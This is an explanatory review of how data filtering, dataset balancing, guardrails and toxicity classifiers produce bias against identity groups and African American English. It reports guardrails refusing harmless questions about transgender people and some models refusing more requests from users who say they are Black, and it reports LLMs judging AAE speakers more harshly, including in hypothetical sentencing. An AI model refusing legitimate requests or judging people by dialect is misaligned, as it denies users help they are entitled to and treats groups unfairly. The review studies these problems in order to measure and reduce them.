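The usual argument for filtering is that a model that has seen less abuse should write less of it. Another argument concerns security, since anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public and may undo whatever good behaviour its developers added at the end of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the original text gives more lasting protection, because retraining then has to supply the missing knowledge. Its evidence concerns dangerous biology, and the argument may carry over poorly to hate speech because insults are much easier to learn than virology.

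The experiment suggests that a blocklist works better when a classifier reviews the documents it matches. The researchers lost 9.36% of the text for the final phase of training when they deleted every document that matched their list of terms, but only 4.96% when a classifier reviewed the matches first. For identity terms, this review could keep harmless documents, such as a wedding announcement that contains a blocked word.

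Opponents of filtering say that a model needs to see abuse to recognize it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, cite earlier research in which toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering most kinds of questions. They then tested whether adding toxic text can produce a less toxic model in the end.

They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25%. After pretraining, they tried several ways of making the models more polite:

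- Prompting: the instructions ask for respectful and unbiased text.
- DPO (direct preference optimization): further training on pairs of answers teaches the model to prefer the better one.
- Steering: the researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and push the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes.

The table shows average toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen, from 0 to 100, as scored by Perspective.

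| Pretraining text | No correction | Prompting | DPO | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| With 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The first column shows the effect of pretraining alone. The 4chan text made the model more toxic, which supports the case for filtering. The other columns show how later correction changes that effect. Every correction method worked better on the model that had seen 4chan, though the benefit under steering began to shrink once the share of 4chan text passed 10%.

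Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in which to store them, so rare ones have to share. They measure the overlap between a concept i and its closest neighbour as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is the unit vector for a concept. If toxicity overlaps with some unrelated concept, pushing a model away from toxicity damages the unrelated concept too. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, the overlap fell as a rare pattern became more frequent. In the larger models, simple classifiers could read toxicity from the internal activations slightly more accurately after training on 4chan.

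Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the toxicity scores don't measure. Average error rose from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model (error 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model. The 4chan model is still less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but it loses this advantage on a set of prompts that doesn't focus on particular groups, where it scores 14.3 against 13.3.

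Li and colleagues measured how toxic the models' text was but not how the models treated harmless mentions of gay or deaf people, which is the most important question for identity terms. Text from 4chan would presumably worsen sentiment parity, because its users write about minorities mostly to insult them. If the model represents "gay" as close to "toxic" as a result, steering it away from toxicity could also steer it away from the subject of gay people, and Perspective would still give its text low toxicity scores. But a model with a sharper concept of toxicity might instead separate abuse from the names of its targets. Comparing the two steered models on friendly prompts about each group could show which happens.

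*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives a different reason to filter less. When trained for long enough, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered web text than on text from any of five filters. The tests used at most 10 billion tokens, and the filters didn't target toxicity. But if the result holds at full scale, builders would lose one of their main reasons to use the quality filters that delete most of the text.

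### South Asian identities in ten languages

Li and colleagues controlled both pretraining and later correction, so they could separate the effects of the two, which is usually impossible in studies of finished models. Elbouanani and colleagues found weaker bias between countries in models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that later training helps, but those models may also differ from the others in other ways.

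In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) examined open-ended writing, where bias is harder to spot than in a toxicity score. They asked for stories, to-do lists, and descriptions of hobbies and values, in ten languages including Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and Tamil. The requests described 48 kinds of people by religion (Hindu or Muslim), gender, marital status and number of children. Repeating each request 70 times produced 100,800 texts.

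The researchers translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 words linked to South Asian expectations about family and gender. They weighted each word's frequency in the texts about a group by

log [(N + 1) / (d + 1)] + 1

where N is the number of combinations of a group and a task, and d is how many of those combinations the word appears in. With 48 groups and three tasks, N is 144. A word that appears in every combination has a weight of 1, and a word that appears in only one has a weight of about 5.3, so the score highlights words that set a group apart.

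To-do lists showed the sharpest differences. Those for women featured "clean", "chore" and "housewife", while those for men had a weak link to "responsibility". In stories, "isolate" stood out for single Muslim mothers and "fight" for divorced men. Asking the model to remove bias from its own text made little difference. A detailed request reduced the scores slightly in Dravidian languages such as Tamil but had no notable effect in Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi.

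None of these words is hostile, and a toxicity filter would leave them all in place. The list also includes favourable words, so "happy" in a story about a married man raises the bias score just as "lonely" does in one about a single man. A text can therefore score high without being unkind, because a high score means only that it follows an expectation about the group.

The model was mT0-xxl, released in 2022 and already trained to follow instructions. The results don't show whether the stereotypes came from the web text or from that later training, and they are weak evidence about the chat models of 2026.

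### Identity terms in safety filters

Many companies place a separate model, called a guardrail, between the user and the chat model to block harmful requests and answers. If the guardrail flags a harmless question about transgender people, the user gets a refusal even if the chat model would have answered well. Correcting the chat model's training data wouldn't help, because the guardrail learns from separate labelled examples.

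Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails on sentences from the web in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, entering each sentence as if a user had typed it. They also ran four filters that developers use on pretraining text. The table gives the percentage of sentences each guardrail flagged, among those that at least one of the four filters had flagged. For Qwen3Guard, this includes sentences rated "controversial".

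| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men. Stranisci and colleagues describe this as an erasure that happens twice, once when builders filter the training text and again when people use the model.

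The identity terms may not be the cause, though. In this selection of sentences, 76.8% of those about transgender people contained a word from C4's mostly sexual blocklist, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The guardrails' flagging rates rise by nearly the same proportion. For every 100 sentences that the blocklist flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged about 89 for transgender people and 90 for cisgender people. If the guardrails were reacting mainly to sexual content, they would produce much the same gap without any bias against the word "transgender". Sexual content may also explain the audit's most striking figure. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but 99.3% of those sentences contained a blocklisted word, so many of them may come from pornography or escort advertisements. The audit doesn't include a swap test, which would change "transgender"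 to "cisgender" in the same sentence and show whether the term itself affects the result.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each document. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the pretraining filters flagged. These shares probably overstate how often the systems are wrong in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students' test, whether a text belongs in a training corpus, is also more lenient than whether a chat model should respond to it.

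The students' reasons show why a single rule is hard to write. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as merchandise, but they chose to keep 22 similar ones because sex workers would otherwise vanish from the corpus. All four pretraining filters also missed 2,948 sentences in which MD-Judge found harmful portrayals or toxic language.

Safety filters can also react to how people write, even when the text contains no identity term. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects while keeping their meaning. One text filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate was no higher for Indian English than for standard American English, and it was lower for Jamaican English. Another filter, OMod, missed more of the toxic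 prompts when they were in dialect.

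## Bias that remains when word counts are balanced

A dataset in which every identity term has the right share of toxic examples can still train a biased classifier. The classifier may learn the bias from word pairs, wrong labels, or dialect features. Researchers disagree about what balancing single words can achieve, partly because their goals differ.

### The case for balancing single words

Gardner and colleagues make the most general case for balancing, arguing that no single word should carry information about the label because meaning comes from how words combine. Models rely on single words even when the imbalance is slight. Gardner and colleagues studied SNLI, a dataset for training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each answer, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it by their statistical test and the 50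 least associated, and gave a trained model each word alone. The average probability of the answer was higher for the strongly associated words than for the weakly associated ones, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". The strongly associated words included everyday ones such as "for" and "there", which are only slightly skewed but very common. By the same logic, a small skew in a common identity term such as "women" could matter as much as a large one in a rare term.

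They also worked out that, under simplified assumptions, editing sentences removes a skew when the edits reverse the label about half the time. In one set of yes/no questions, edits reversed the answer 43% of the time for a typical word, and the edited questions had little skew left. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews looked as skewed as the originals. If 70% of the reviews containing some word are positive, and editors reverse every label but leave the word in place, only 30% of the edited reviews containing it will be positive. The two skews cancel only if the dataset includes both the originals and the edited copies. This matters for datasets like that of Vidgen and colleagues, whose edits were meant to reverse the label every time.

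### An identity term and a second word

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing single words leaves combinations of words predictive. Its example is a dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorize the pairs. It will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

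The same thing can happen with an identity term. Take an invented dataset of 400 sentences:

| | With "airport" | Without "airport" |
|---|---|---|
| With "Muslim" | 100 sentences, all toxic | 100 sentences, all harmless |
| Without "Muslim" | 100 sentences, all harmless | 100 sentences, all toxic |

Half of the sentences with "Muslim" are toxic, as are half of those with "airport" and half of the whole dataset. Both words therefore have base-rate parity and meet Gardner and colleagues' stricter condition. Yet knowing which of the two words, if any, a sentence contains is enough to determine its label.

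Naive Bayes can't exploit this. Each word multiplies the odds of toxicity by one, so every sentence scores 50% if the other words are neutral. A neural network can. Let M be 1 if a sentence contains "Muslim" and 0 if not, and let A do the same for "airport". The rule

score = 1 − 2M − 2A + 4MA

gives +1 to every toxic sentence and −1 to every harmless one. A network that learned this rule would get all 400 sentences right, and would then flag "My Muslim neighbour drove me to the airport".

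The same pattern can occur with less extreme numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are toxic. "Muslim" and "airport" each appear in 50 sentences, and they appear together in only five, all of them toxic. If the other 90 sentences with either word are harmless, each word has a toxic share of 10%, the same as the base rate, while the pair has a toxic share of 100%. A keyword search for complaints about terrorism could easily produce a similar pattern.

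A builder could also balance the pair by adding 100 sentences with the opposite label to each cell of the table, which would bring all four cells to 50%. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that this process has no natural stopping point. If a builder balanced every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, even complete sentences would be labeled toxic half the time, and a model would have nothing left to learn.

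Even so, a builder who cares about identity terms can stop balancing much earlier. A model can still learn that "disgusting" is a bad sign after "Muslim" and "airport" are balanced as a pair. The practical obstacle is the number of pairs, since Dixon and colleagues' 51 identity terms and a vocabulary of 28,000 words like SNLI's make about 1.4 million. Most would never occur, so a builder could reasonably check only the common ones, but that would still miss longer combinations.

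Gardner and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They concede that choosing single words as the features to balance is somewhat arbitrary, and that dataset builders may also want to control more complex patterns.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether balancing is desirable at all. They think models need default assumptions because people leave so much unsaid. For example, someone who asks who the president is usually means the current president of their own country. But Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social bias, where they see good reason to stop a model from falling back on a stereotype. Their only objection to balancing identity terms is therefore that it is a limited remedy.

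They would rather give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and allow them to give no answer when the text is unclear. A sentiment model they tried rated a review positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer had said only that the film, to their "great surprise", wasn't what they expected. A toxicity classifier with an "unclear" option could pass such cases to a moderator, but this would add the cost of paying the moderator.

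### Whether changing the word should change the label

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word should change the label, which word counts conflate. Suppose 80% of review sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing "sushi" with "pizza" in "the sushi was delicious" doesn't make the sentence any more favourable. "Delicious" also predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "greasy" does change the meaning.

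A word can also affect a sentence's label without predicting it. If writers used "is delicious" and "isn't delicious" equally often, half the sentences with "delicious" would be positive, even though the label depends on the word. Counts alone can't show whether a word affects the label, so Eisenstein concludes that knowledge of the language and the task is also needed. The skews most worth removing are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word shouldn't change the label.

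Identity terms mostly fit that description, which is a better reason for lexical parity than the claim that no word should ever predict a label. The insult "That's so gay" is one exception. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that when the label depends on a word, dataset builders should not require an even split of labels or a prediction that stays the same when the word changes.

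Eisenstein's distinction also suggests a better test for the four-cell dataset, a swap test, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an "invariance test". Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in the sentence about the airport would drop the score from +1 to −1, exposing a fault that does not show in the word counts. But the tester has to think of a sentence with "airport" in it. In a sentence without that word, the same swap would raise the score from −1 to +1, and the two signed changes would average to zero.

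### Balanced tweets and false positives

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether less skewed data produce a less biased classifier. They trained the language model RoBERTa to classify about 86,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues' collection, 37% of them toxic.

One approach was to train on only a third of the tweets. AFLite removes tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that these tweets contain shortcuts. DataMaps tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training, and sorts the tweets into "easy" (high confidence), "hard" (low confidence) and "ambiguous" (confidence that keeps changing).

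The table shows results for ordinary identity terms such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". The toxic shares are calculated from the published correlations, assuming that the terms appear in 4.4% of each set of tweets, as they do in the full training data.

| Training tweets | Correlation of terms with toxic label | Toxic share of tweets with the terms | Harmless tweets with the terms wrongly flagged |
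|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 47% | 10.2% |
| Random third | 0.035 | 45% | 9.3% |
| AFLite third | 0.043 | 47% | 11.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 40% | 7.4% |
| Hard third | 0.008 | 39% | 6.3% |
| Easy third | 0.077 | 55% | 5.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that weaker associations in the data may not lead to a less biased model. Training on the hard third, which comes close to base-rate parity, reduced false positives by about a third compared with a random sample of the same size. But the model trained on the easy third, the most skewed subset, had the fewest false positives.

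The easy third is less successful than it looks. F1 on tweets with identity terms fell from 89.8 to 86.8, so the model probably missed more abuse, and the difference from the hard third is within the variation between training runs. Still, ranking the six sets by word counts would have put the easy third last.

The other approach changes the training instead of the data. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa together with a simple model that saw only a list of suspect words, then discarded the simple model. During training, the simple model accounts for whatever those words predict, which pushes RoBERTa to learn from the rest of the text. When the list contained swear words, RoBERTa flagged 43.7% of harmless tweets with swearing, down from 64.7% with ordinary training. But accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false positives for identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. When the list also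 included slurs and identity terms, the false positive rate for identity terms was 11.2%, no better than with ordinary training.

### African American English in labelled tweets

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many African Americans. Sentences in AAE often contain no identity term. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

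Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of tweets, one collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Founta and colleagues. They compared false positives on tweets in AAE with those on tweets in the English typical of white users, using a program that estimates dialect from a tweet's words.

| Training tweets | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
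| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These are errors even by the annotators' standard, because the annotators had not given those tweets that label. One likely cause is that Davidson and colleagues also used a keyword search, with terms from an online list of hate speech. Annotators labelled 77% of the results offensive.

The bias carried over to new tweets by people who had reported their own race. On average, the classifier trained on Davidson's data gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. Sap and colleagues had no toxicity labels for these tweets and assumed that the two groups' tweets were equally toxic on average.

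Balancing one or two words wouldn't remove the skew. In Davidson's data, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label. Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations in Davidson's and Founta's data, each time leaving out all tweets that contained a particular word, and the correlations hardly changed. The exception was the "hateful" label in Founta's data, where leaving out a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed cut the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05.

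### What annotators know about the writer

Some of the original labels were probably wrong. Sap and colleagues asked three groups of crowdworkers to judge the same sample of 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, the second saw the text and its estimated dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

| Information given | Could it offend anyone? | Does it offend you? |
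|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing a tweet's dialect made workers noticeably less likely to think the tweet could offend anyone, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves. Knowing the author's race had a statistically significant effect on both answers.

The instructions may have caused part of the difference in answers. They told both informed groups that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples from AAE. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the study had no separate panel of AAE speakers to show which set of answers was closest to their own.

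Even so, the experiment shows that any parity figure can hide labelling errors. Suppose 100 tweets contain the word "Black" and 10 of them are toxic, but annotators who don't know the dialect mark another 30 as toxic, so the measured share is 40%. If the base rate is 10%, a builder can reach parity by adding 300 harmless tweets with the word. The 30 mislabelled tweets will still be in the dataset, teaching a classifier to treat features of AAE as toxic.

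### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such labels automatically. They gave GPT-3 four example translations from AAE into white-aligned English, then had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If a classifier judged the translation of a tweet labeled toxic to be harmless, they relabeled the tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% on average.

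The table compares relabelling with the methods Zhou and colleagues had used for identity terms. The last two columns come from 12,000 other tweets whose authors reported their race.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African Americans flagged | Tweets by white people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
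| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling did best on AAE tweets and left the smallest gap between Black and white authors, though it changed fewer than 2% of the training labels. With relabelling, the model flagged Black authors 1.53 times as often as white authors, compared with 1.74 times with no correction. Training on the hard third of the data also reduced false positives on AAE, but it raised the ratio slightly, to 1.84. Training on a random third lowered it to 1.60, so small differences in this ratio probably mean little.

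F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6 after relabelling. However, the researchers measured F1 against test labels from the same annotators, so a model that no longer reproduced the annotators' mistakes would score lower.

GPT-3 removed swearing as well as dialect. It turned "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", so a change in the classifier's label could come from the missing swear word. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE. They recommend human translations and annotators who speak the dialect. This costs more than adding harmless Wikipedia passages, but it addresses a problem that those passages can't fix.

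### Language models and unnamed groups

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models could describe Black people favorably when a prompt named them, yet describe speakers of African American English (AAE) harshly. They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. They gave the models the prompt "a person who says [text] tends to be", which never mentions race, and compared the probability of each possible next word when the text was in AAE and when it was in standard American English. One pair of texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

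They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with each prompt:

- African Americans, named: passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant
- Speakers of AAE, with no mention of race: suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant

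Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. In trials where the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers to death. Courts don't decide cases this way, but employers do use software to screen applicants' social media posts, where dialect could have a similar effect.

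Hofmann and colleagues checked whether the models responded negatively to any unusual English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern. Each of eight grammatical or spelling features of AAE, such as "finna" for "going to", was enough alone to evoke the stereotypes.

Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, reduced prejudice only when the prompt named the group. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans averaged 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For speakers of African American English, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models showed less prejudice against the named group but more against the dialect.

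Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers mostly recognize racism when it names its target, so that is the kind they filter out and train away. Web text also contains parodies of Black speech, and the usual feedback datasets lack examples that teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally. They didn't retrain a model to test this explanation. If it is right, a corpus could use the word "Black" mostly in positive contexts and still train a model to treat the way many Black people write with contempt.

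### Later models

More recent models still show bias against dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their translations into standard English from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the AAE tweets less favourably, and the gap widened when both versions were presented side by side, as might happen when a model ranks job applicants.

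Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's findings, but the experiments differ. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without showing the models any text in the dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and still showed the tweet. A model could have learned to describe a group favorably when it is named and still be biased against text in that group's dialect.

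Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the score the standard version had received. This resembles the logit pairing Garg and colleagues used for identity terms. The training reduced the gap for some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but did so less reliably in side-by-side comparisons. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the newest models.

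Prejudice against a dialect doesn't always lead to worse service. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías found that two small open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was in African American English. The answers to dialect requests were less guarded and had more negative content on politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guidelines, so native speakers' requests might produce different results.

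The problem extends beyond American dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared housing-related judgments about speakers of standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias linked to both race and the prestige of the language variety. Balancing the word "Nigerian" across positive and negative contexts would not reveal either bias.

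### Who is harmed, and what a count can show

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) criticize research on bias for often failing to say who is harmed, how, and why it matters. They reviewed 146 papers. Thirty gave unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About a third of the papers gave no ethical reason, and many of those treated bias as a problem of accuracy. Blodgett and colleagues warn that researchers may address "only what is convenient to measure or mitigate".

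Lexical parity is open to this criticism. Suppose a builder reports that 50% of sentences with "deaf" are toxic, compared with 10% overall. These percentages don't show whether the harm falls on deaf people whose posts a website deletes or on readers who keep seeing deaf people insulted. Dixon and colleagues considered how different websites might use a biased score, but their equality differences don't measure any of those outcomes.

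Blodgett and colleagues use African American English (AAE) as an example of what a fuller account of bias would include. A classifier that flags the dialect can get its speakers' posts removed and force them to change how they write. It also reinforces the old belief that AAE is bad English, a belief that has hurt its speakers in school, in court and when looking for housing. On this view, lowering error rates is only part of the remedy, and the people affected should also have a say in whether anyone builds the classifier.

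Word counts still have practical advantages, since they are quick and anyone can check them. Given the texts, the labels and a list of terms, a second team needs only seconds to recalculate the share of texts containing "deaf" that are labelled toxic, and it should get the same number. Interviews with deaf users take months, and two teams may draw different conclusions from them. Counting can also reveal a serious fault before anyone trains a model, as it could have done with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

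This is a good reason to count words, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because Blodgett and colleagues are worried about convenience. Builders can use a bad count to decide where to look, but a good count is much weaker evidence that bias is absent, because counting can't detect the airport pair or the mislabelled AAE tweets. Builders could meet part of the criticism with little extra work by stating, next to each parity figure, what will happen to a post that the classifier flags and whose posts it is likely to flag.
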